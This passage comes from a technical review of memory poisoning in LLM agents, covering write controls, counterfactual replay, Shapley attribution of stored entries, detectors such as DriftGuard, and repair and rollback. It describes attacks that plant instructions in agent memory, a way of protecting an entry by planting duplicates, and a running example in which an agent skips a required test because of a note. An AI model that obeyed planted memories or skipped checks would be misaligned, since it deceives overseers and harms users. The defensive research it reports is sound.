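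The threshold becomes a problem over long chains of rewriting. In one of the paper's simulated schedules, the weight is 0.9 at the first rewrite and falls by 30 per cent with each later one, reaching about 0.31 at the fourth and 0.22 at the fifth. With a threshold of 0.3, an external label would disappear at the fifth rewrite.

Trust labels alone would not stop A's note, because A is a trusted agent on the same team. Ouyang and Hou add rules for which sources may authorise each detail of an action. For example, a trusted bill or a new request from the user can supply a payment's recipient, but an external to-do item can't. A similar rule might let only a person or a reviewed project file authorise skipping a test, so B would have to run it. But someone has to write such a rule in advance, and they may not think skipping a slow test is sensitive enough to need one.

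The evidence for the full MemLineage system is still limited. Its main tests use scripted agents instead of a real model. In six banking cases with a real model and a deliberately vulnerable set-up, the attack succeeded every time without the defence and never with it. With the default set-up, the attack succeeded in only one of six cases even without a defence.

### The cost of write controls

Das and colleagues also measured how much each defence interfered with the email assistant's ordinary work, using seven types of task. The table gives results with Gemini 3.1 Pro for a memory that searches chunks of past conversations and for Mem0, which stores extracted facts.

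| Control | Conversation search: attack success (%) | Conversation search: average task success (%) | Mem0: attack success (%) | Mem0: average task success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 99 | 80 | 94 |
| Store only the user's own messages | 5 | 89 | 10 | 76 |
| Store nothing after reading outside content | 5 | 71 | 5 | 66 |
| Limit each stored item to 80 characters | 30 | 89 | 20 | 79 |
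| Store labels and block sending | 0 | 71 | 0 | 65 |

The averages don't show which tasks failed. With labels that blocked sending, the assistant could no longer read an email and then send a reply in the same session without the user stepping in. Storing only the user's messages lowered the average less, but with conversation search, the assistant's success at recalling its own earlier suggestions fell from 95 to 25 per cent. The averages also weight all seven task types equally, though a person who mostly asks the assistant to remember facts would lose less than someone who uses it to answer email.

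Torres and colleagues report much smaller costs for a defence that judges each entry separately. They simulated an office assistant with 32 emails and calendar events over five days, using five memory systems and four models. Their middle write policy has a model score each proposed entry. One of its formulas is

$$V = t\,(1-o)$$

where $t$ is higher for instructions than for facts, and $o$ is higher for sources that are easier to identify and closer to the user. The policy rejects an entry if $V$ is 0.6 or more, or if the entry doesn't seem useful enough. An instruction from an untrusted email has $t = 1$ and $o = 0.2$, so $V = 0.8$ and the policy rejects it. If A's note counted as an instruction from an internal source, with $o = 0.8$, $V$ would be only 0.2, so the note would pass this check.

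The strictest policy uses a seven-point checklist and a second model that checks for signs that an attacker has manipulated the first. Without a defence, the memory systems stored about 98 per cent of harmful entries, and agents acted on harmful entries about 60 per cent of the time. With this policy, the systems stored an average of 15 per cent with three newer models (GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash), but 77 per cent with the older Llama-3.1-8B. Also rechecking entries at retrieval kept the average success rate of the whole attack below 12 per cent with the newer models and at 20 per cent with Llama.

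With the A-Mem memory system, either the strictest policy or the retrieval screen lowered the score for how closely agents' answers matched reference answers by 0.01 to 0.04 for most models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The accuracy of tool use changed little. Llama's score fell more because it rejected many legitimate entries. ExpeL, a memory system that stores past action plans, also tended to do worse as the policies became stricter. The policy also requires at least one extra model call for each proposed entry.

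The small loss doesn't mean this defence is better than blocking sensitive actions. Torres and colleagues tested only attackers who did not know about the defence, whereas Das and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. The simulated week was also short and contained few of the unusual but legitimate messages that a strict policy might reject. An overall task score doesn't show how many such messages a system rejected, so Lin and colleagues propose separately reporting the share of legitimate writes it accepts.

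## Tracing a behaviour to stored entries and repairing the store

An agent may skip a test because of its training or because of a note it has just read. The action looks the same in both cases, but retraining the model leaves the note in place, and deleting the note doesn't change a habit in the weights. So investigators need to know which caused the behaviour before they try to fix it.

### Failures blamed on the wrong cause

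Ahad and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented company whose agents start putting customer identifiers in reports. The company retrains the model, but the identifiers return because the cause is a document planted in the shared store, like the false policies described in the previous section.

They then tested whether three automated methods would find the cause of 64 failures in a simulated system, all due to planted documents of this kind. The methods came from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark for identifying which agent caused a failure and at which step. Each uses a language model to examine the log of a failed run.

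| How the method reads the log | Blamed memory | Blamed the model | Could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Binary search | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| Step by step | 0 | 0 | 64 |

The paper's abstract states that the attribution system attributed all 64 failures to the model, but only one of the three methods did so. Every failure was caused by memory, so a method that always gave "memory" as the cause would have scored 100 per cent. The test therefore shows that these methods can miss a memory problem, but it does not measure how well they distinguish memory failures from model failures. Ahad and colleagues also compare the results with the 53.5 per cent accuracy that Who&When reports for ordinary failures, although that figure is for a different task, identifying the responsible agent.

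They write that 31 organisations are caught in this cycle of retraining. But that figure comes from the Microsoft study described earlier, where the 31 companies were planting recommendations, so it is not evidence that anyone has retrained a model without success.

### What the indistinguishability theorem covers

Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that it can be impossible to tell whether a poisoned entry or a misaligned model caused a behaviour. They argue that for any series of logs from a system with a poisoned entry, a misaligned model with a clean store could produce an identical series. To construct this second system, they replace the poisoned entry with harmless filler and train the model to break the rule equally often. They conclude that no audit of the model, including adversarial testing and retraining, can distinguish the two systems.

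The logs in the proof include the retrieved text, so one contains the planted document and the other contains filler. The proof assumes that the auditor learns nothing from this difference, because the document reads like ordinary policy and safety classifiers pass it. But someone could read the document and ask whether the company ever issued it. In 59 of 65 cases, gpt-oss-20b also cited the planted document in its reasoning as the authority for including the identifier.

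The proof also covers only logs from normal operation. If an auditor runs both models with a clean store, the misaligned model will still break the rule and the other will stop breaking it. The theorem therefore applies to auditors who neither examine the store nor vary it, and it is a reason to test the model and the store separately.

When building their test set, Ahad and colleagues compared outputs with and without each of 70 documents in the store. They excluded five documents because gpt-oss-20b included the prohibited identifier just as often without them. For the other 65, adding the document raised the share of outputs containing a prohibited identifier by an average of 69 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b and by 51 to 64 points for four other models.

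### Counterfactual replay

*Counterfactual replay* means running a task again with an entry removed or replaced to see whether the behaviour changes. To test whether agent A's note made agent B skip the slow test, an investigator could do the following:

1. Restore the state just before B's decision, including the request, the code, the model version, the settings and the retrieved entries. Use copies of any tools, so that the replay doesn't send a second email or merge a change twice.
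2. Let B continue with the note in its context.
3. Restore the same state and let B continue without the note.
4. Repeat both versions, because a model can act differently on identical input.
5. Compare how often B skips the test in each version.

If B skips the test in a share $p_1$ of $n$ runs with the note and a share $p_0$ of $n$ runs without it, the estimated effect and its standard error are

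$$\hat{\Delta} = p_1 - p_0, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

Suppose B skips the test in 18 of 20 runs with the note and 1 of 20 without it. The estimated effect is 0.85 with a standard error of about 0.08, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Detecting weaker effects takes more runs. If the note raises the true chance of skipping only from 5 to 30 per cent, a single pair of runs will show the expected difference about 29 per cent of the time. Some methods take a majority vote over three runs. With the note in place, that vote would record a skip only 22 per cent of the time, so the investigator would usually wrongly rule out a note that causes many skipped tests over hundreds of tasks. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a method that resamples the agent's choice at one step, runs the task forward many times and reports how often the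 bad outcome still occurs, with a confidence interval.

If the program always retrieves five entries, deleting the note also brings in a sixth, which might itself affect B's behaviour. Replacing the note with neutral text of similar length avoids this.

The same problem limits what anyone can learn from ordinary logs. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) proves that if every run retrieves the same number of entries, the data can't determine any single entry's contribution. A simple additive model shows why. Let the expected score of a run be a baseline $b$ plus a contribution $v_i$ from each of its $k$ retrieved entries:

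$$b + \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i = (b - ka) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} (v_i + a)$$

Both sides are equal for any $a$, so the logs fit either set of values. We could use them to tell whether one entry is better than another, but not whether either is better than no entry. That comparison requires some runs that retrieve fewer entries, or none.

### Searching for the entry responsible

An investigator often doesn't know which entry to test. Ahad and colleagues' *counterfactual composition testing* searches for it. The method first reruns the task several times to confirm the violation. It then ranks the entries by how often agents retrieve them, removes the first, and reruns the task. If the violation continues, the method restores that entry and removes the next. It stops at the first removal that ends the violation.

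The test covered 25 scenarios with a planted document and 14 without one. The method found the planted document in 21 of the 25. The headline figure of 87.5 per cent is 21 out of 24, because it excludes a scenario in which the violation did not recur. The method flagged nothing in the 14 scenarios without a planted document but, as with retrieval concentration, the sample is too small to show that false alarms are rare.

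These figures come from the last of six rounds. Between rounds, the researchers added repeat runs for some models and replaced one document. Earlier rounds found 19 to 21 of the 25 documents and raised at most one false alarm, so the choice of round made only a modest difference.

In the other three failures, gpt-oss-20b kept writing patient identifiers after the program had removed the document. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to the model, which they say picks up the habit from clinical vocabulary in earlier outputs. But the system saves its outputs to the shared store, so reports influenced by the document may have kept the behaviour going. Removing those reports too would help separate these explanations.

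Testing all 90 background documents and the one planted document three times each, plus the initial check, would take 276 runs of the whole system. Retrieval records narrow the search. Each of the three agents retrieved three entries, so at most nine could have directly influenced a session, and testing only those takes 30 runs, including the initial check.

Removing an entry can stop the behaviour even if that entry isn't at fault. Suppose B skips the test only when it reads both A's note and a legitimate rule telling agents to follow the team's notes. Removing either would stop the behaviour, so the search would flag whichever it removed first.

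### When two entries say the same thing

Removing one entry at a time can't identify which entries cause a behaviour if the store contains duplicates of them. Suppose two notes each say that agents may skip the slow test, and either is enough to make B skip it. If an investigator removes only one note, B still skips the test because of the other, so each note appears harmless when tested alone. The investigator has to remove both to stop the behaviour.

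The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, handles this case. It adds the entries in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the result when it arrives. Let $v(S)$ be the probability that B skips the test when its context contains the set of notes $S$. Here $v(\emptyset) = 0$, and $v$ is 1 for either note alone and for both together. For the first note,

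$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The second note also receives one half, and together the two account for the whole effect.

*MeClear* (2026) extends the result to any number of duplicates. If any one of $r$ entries is enough to cause a loss of $\Delta$, removing them one at a time assigns zero to each, while the Shapley value assigns each $\Delta/r$. With ten copies, each is assigned a tenth of the loss, so a system that deletes entries responsible for at least a fifth would keep all ten. An attacker could therefore protect an entry by planting several copies.

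Equal shares also don't show how many entries to delete. *Causal Agent Replay* describes the opposite case, in which a failure occurs only when two causes are both present, and the Shapley value again gives each cause one half.

| Case | Both notes present | One removed | Both removed | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either note is enough | Skips test | Skips test | Runs test | ½ |
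| Both notes are needed | Skips test | Runs test | Runs test | ½ |

A practical approach is to remove related entries as a group, such as all those with the same source or similar wording. If the behaviour stops, the investigator can restore each entry in turn while keeping the others out. Any entry that brings the behaviour back on its own must be deleted, however small its Shapley value.

Exact Shapley values soon require many runs, because ten entries have 1,024 subsets and each subset must be run repeatedly. *Causal Agent Replay* estimates the values from a random sample of the orders in which entries can be added, pairing each order with its reverse to reduce noise. Agents that act on a poisoned entry often write new copies of it, as the section on deliberate poisoning described, so duplicates are a realistic problem.

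### Estimating causes without a replay

Replays are too slow to run before every action, so *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-stage method that trains a smaller model to predict the replays' results.

In the first, the researchers collect replays in advance. They restore an agent's state before an action and have GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite one retrieved entry to remove any harmful instruction while keeping its useful facts. They then run the original and altered versions to the end with the same random seed. For each pair, they record whether the rewrite changed the next action, stopped an attack, stopped a rule violation or turned a failed task into a success. They repeat this three times and take a majority vote on each outcome.

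In the second stage, they train Qwen2.5-7B to predict these four answers from what is known before the action: the request, the history so far, the entry and the other retrieved entries. While an agent works, this model scores each entry. If any of an entry's four predictions exceeds a threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the entry before the agent sees it.

Across three poisoning benchmarks and three agent models, the AUC was between 0.77 and 0.94. For agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, the next table shows how many harmful entries each detector found when it wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the harmless ones. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, is the share of DriftGuard's flags that would be correct.

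| Benchmark | Entries that were harmful (%) | Found by Claude Opus 5 with examples (%) | Found by DriftGuard (%) | DriftGuard's flags that were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4 | 53.2 | 66.8 | 31 |
| AgentPoison | 10.6 | 56.2 | 72.6 | 46 |
| MPBench | 4.1 | 39.8 | 55.2 | 19 |

DriftGuard did better than a leading general model, but most of its flags would still be wrong at this setting. A wrong flag leads only to a rewrite, which is less disruptive than deletion. But task success collapsed when the researchers set the threshold so low that the system rewrote nearly every entry.

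As a live defence with a tuned threshold, DriftGuard reduced attack success from between 20 and 77 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent across three attacks and three further benchmarks. Task success rose in every case. The system added 1.52 seconds and 986 tokens per task, mostly for rewriting. Pan and colleagues measured 6.19 seconds and 2,603 tokens for A-MemGuard, and found direct replay about 20 times slower than DriftGuard. These figures exclude generating the training data, which takes 120 altered runs for a ten-step task with four entries at each step.

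The training method has the same weakness as removing entries one at a time. If two poisoned entries are duplicates, rewriting only one doesn't change the agent's behaviour, so the replay labels both as harmless. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture interactions between entries. Still, DriftGuard reduced one attack's success rate on one benchmark from 46.7 to 5.3 per cent, even though that attack planted three poisoned entries per task. The trained model may rely partly on the wording of explicit attacks, which would help less with a less explicit note like A's.

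The labels also depend on GPT-5.6 Sol to remove the harmful part of an entry, and the researchers discard pairs in which the rewrite fails. The training data may therefore contain few false entries that look entirely ordinary.

### Telltale sequences of tool calls

An investigator might also look for a pattern in an agent's actions that reveals a poisoned memory. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) examines one such pattern, in which an agent looks up a stored fact and then sends an email. In the attack it studies, a document plants a rule in the agent's memory to send information to an outside address.

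The pattern appeared in all 289 successful attacks in the main comparison. This is expected, because the agents in those tests could reach the attacker's address only by calling a memory tool.

But agents also look up stored facts before sending legitimate emails. Across 13 models and 4,160 runs, flagging this pattern gave false alarms in 24.7 to 57.6 per cent of harmless cases. If 1 per cent of cases were attacks, at most 3.85 per cent of the alarms would be real. Checking whether the recipient was outside the organisation didn't solve the problem, because that rule flagged all 129 legitimate external emails. The study reverses an earlier recommendation to use the pattern as a first filter.

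The pattern is visible only if the log records each memory lookup as a tool call. Common frameworks such as LangGraph allow this, but it isn't possible in systems where the program inserts memories directly into the prompt, as Copilot does at the start of a session. Where every lookup is logged, the pattern's absence can also help rule out the memory store as the source of an incident. If an agent sent an email without looking anything up, the address probably didn't come from the store.

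The same study shows why changing the store gives better evidence than reading logs. In some earlier runs, agents received the attacker's rule in their context but did not retrieve it from memory, because the store did not contain it. This was first interpreted as the agents' choice. A follow-up kept the context the same and varied only the store. Agents retrieved the rule in all 108 runs when the store contained it and in none of 108 when it did not.

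### Regular tests with and without memory

Replay starts from a failure that someone has noticed. To find problems earlier, a team can regularly run a fixed set of tasks twice, once with the live store and once with an empty one. The set should include requests that the agent ought to refuse, because accuracy can rise while refusals fall. Suppose the monthly results look like this:

| Month | Success with live store (%) | Success with empty store (%) | Difference (points) |
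|---|---|---|---|
| January | 84 | 78 | +6 |
| March | 75 | 78 | −3 |
| May | 71 | 65 | +6 |

In March, only the result with the live store has fallen, so the team should look for bad entries written since January. By May, both results are lower than in January, but the store helps as much as it did then. Something outside the store has probably changed, such as the model, its instructions or a tool.

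Such changes can also be noise. If the set has 100 tasks and the agent attempts each once, the standard error of the nine-point change between January and March is about eight points if the runs are independent. With 1,000 tasks, it would be about 2.5 points. Comparing the same tasks each month and repeating each one makes the result more precise. The puzzle experiments in the section on drift used a similar comparison, which showed that GPT-5.5's store had gone from slightly helpful to harmful.

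The test runs should use a read-only copy of the store so that they don't add entries to the live one. The instructions should stay the same when the store is empty, since a different prompt can change behaviour by itself. The test runs can still miss an entry that none of the tasks retrieves. For example, A's note would affect the results only if the task set included a change to the code that the slow test covers. Adding recent failures and tasks drawn from retrieval records to the set would make such gaps less likely.

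The store may contain a problem even if the agent behaves badly both with and without it. In the five cases that Ahad and colleagues excluded, the planted document contained an instruction to write the prohibited identifier, but the model also wrote it without the document. Retraining that model might remove this tendency but leave the instruction in the store.

### Quarantine, deletion and rollback

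*Quarantine* keeps an entry but stops the program from retrieving it. This is a good first step because it limits further harm while someone runs the replays and is easy to reverse if the entry turns out to be correct. Deletion removes the entry, and rollback also undoes what followed from it.

The simplest rollback restores an old copy of the store. If A wrote the note on 3 March, restoring the copy from 2 March removes the note and everything derived from it, but also discards every useful entry written since then. A selective rollback removes only the affected entries, but someone has to find them first.

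The entries derived from A's note include the merged rule "Skip slow tests for small changes" and the records of tasks in which agents followed either the note or the rule. An investigator can look for such entries using the records of parent entries described in the previous section or, if there are none, by comparing dated copies of the store. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues identify the original poisoned entries by comparing copies from before and after the session in which an attack arrived. They then look for later entries with the same content, including entries that were harmless until an agent rewrote them to include it. This method depends on a judge recognising the content in new wording.

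Different kinds of entry need different repairs. *MemTX* (2026) describes a system that withdraws a false belief, quarantines any summaries, profiles and shared copies based on it, and marks them for rebuilding from the remaining sources. If an agent has acted on the belief, the system records that the action must be reversed or, if it can't be, lists it as permanent harm. In the paper's example, a false belief about refund eligibility leads to a refund that the system can only flag. For B, repair would include running the slow test on the code it changed.

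*MemTX* cannot repair an entry that has no recorded origin. Ding and colleagues note that summaries often destroy this information, so entries in a store that summarises heavily may be untraceable. They also cite work in which supposedly forgotten information resurfaced when someone asked for it indirectly or under another name.

Deleting every affected entry can remove some that have other support. If a separate, reliable source also shows that the test takes twenty minutes, that fact should stay. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) describes a method that keeps entries with independent support and reruns only the steps relevant to the answer.

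### How well repair works

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that withdraws everything derived from a bad source before it repairs anything. The system then builds replacements from the remaining evidence and makes each one available only after checking it and everything it depends on. Agents' exposure to invalid memories was zero, compared with 69.8 to 94.3 per cent in systems that did not follow the chain of derived entries.

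The zero follows largely from the design and from complete records, because if the system knows every derived entry and withdraws them all, none can remain visible. Deciding what to rebuild is harder. Suppose a skill is worth 5 units and costs 2 to rebuild, but depends on a summary that is worth 1 and costs 3. Rebuilding the summary alone loses 2 units, but rebuilding both gains 1. Zhao and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can find the best combination for any such set of values, costs and dependencies.

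*memorywire* (2026) reports a comparison of seven recovery methods on a store with 30 poisoned entries. Its score rewards removing bad entries (*ER*), keeping useful ones (*UR*) and preventing the bad ones from returning (*RR*):

$$\mathrm{RC} = \frac{2\,ER\cdot UR}{ER + UR}\times RR$$

Doing nothing and wiping the store both score zero, since the first removes no bad entries and the second keeps no useful ones. Deleting all entries from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64. It removed four of the five types of poisoned entry but not the type that the paper calls entangled. A method based on content detectors scored 0.036 because the detectors look for attack phrases and leaked secrets, not plausible falsehoods.

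The largest claimed effect on behaviour comes from *Memory Poisoning Propagation and Repair Mechanism in Multi-Agent Collaborative Environments*, the unreviewed preprint mentioned in the previous section. It reports that isolating and rewriting suspicious memories reduced the rate of wrong actions from 15.6 to 2.3 per cent and the spread of poisoning between agents by 78.1 per cent. The experiments used simulated robots, and the paper names no language model, so it is unclear whether the results apply to agents that read text. The paper reports how well the system detected poisoned memories but gives no separate result for repairing them.

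The formula for triggering a rewrite raises a further doubt. Each memory receives a score of

$$0.5P + 0.3D + 0.2C$$

where $P$ is the estimated probability of poisoning, $D$ is how far the memory has spread and $C$ is how much it conflicts with other knowledge. The system rewrites memories that score above 0.75. If each term lies between 0 and 1, a memory that is certainly poisoned and conflicts as much as possible, but has not yet spread, scores only 0.70. The system would wait for it to spread before rewriting it. The preprint is therefore weak evidence that repair works in language-model agents.

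None of these results shows that a repaired agent will behave correctly on later tasks. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends checking that an entry's influence is gone as well as its record. For A's note, that would mean giving B the same code change again with the repaired store and seeing whether it runs the slow test. The team should also repeat the check after the system consolidates its remaining records, since those records could produce the same rule again.
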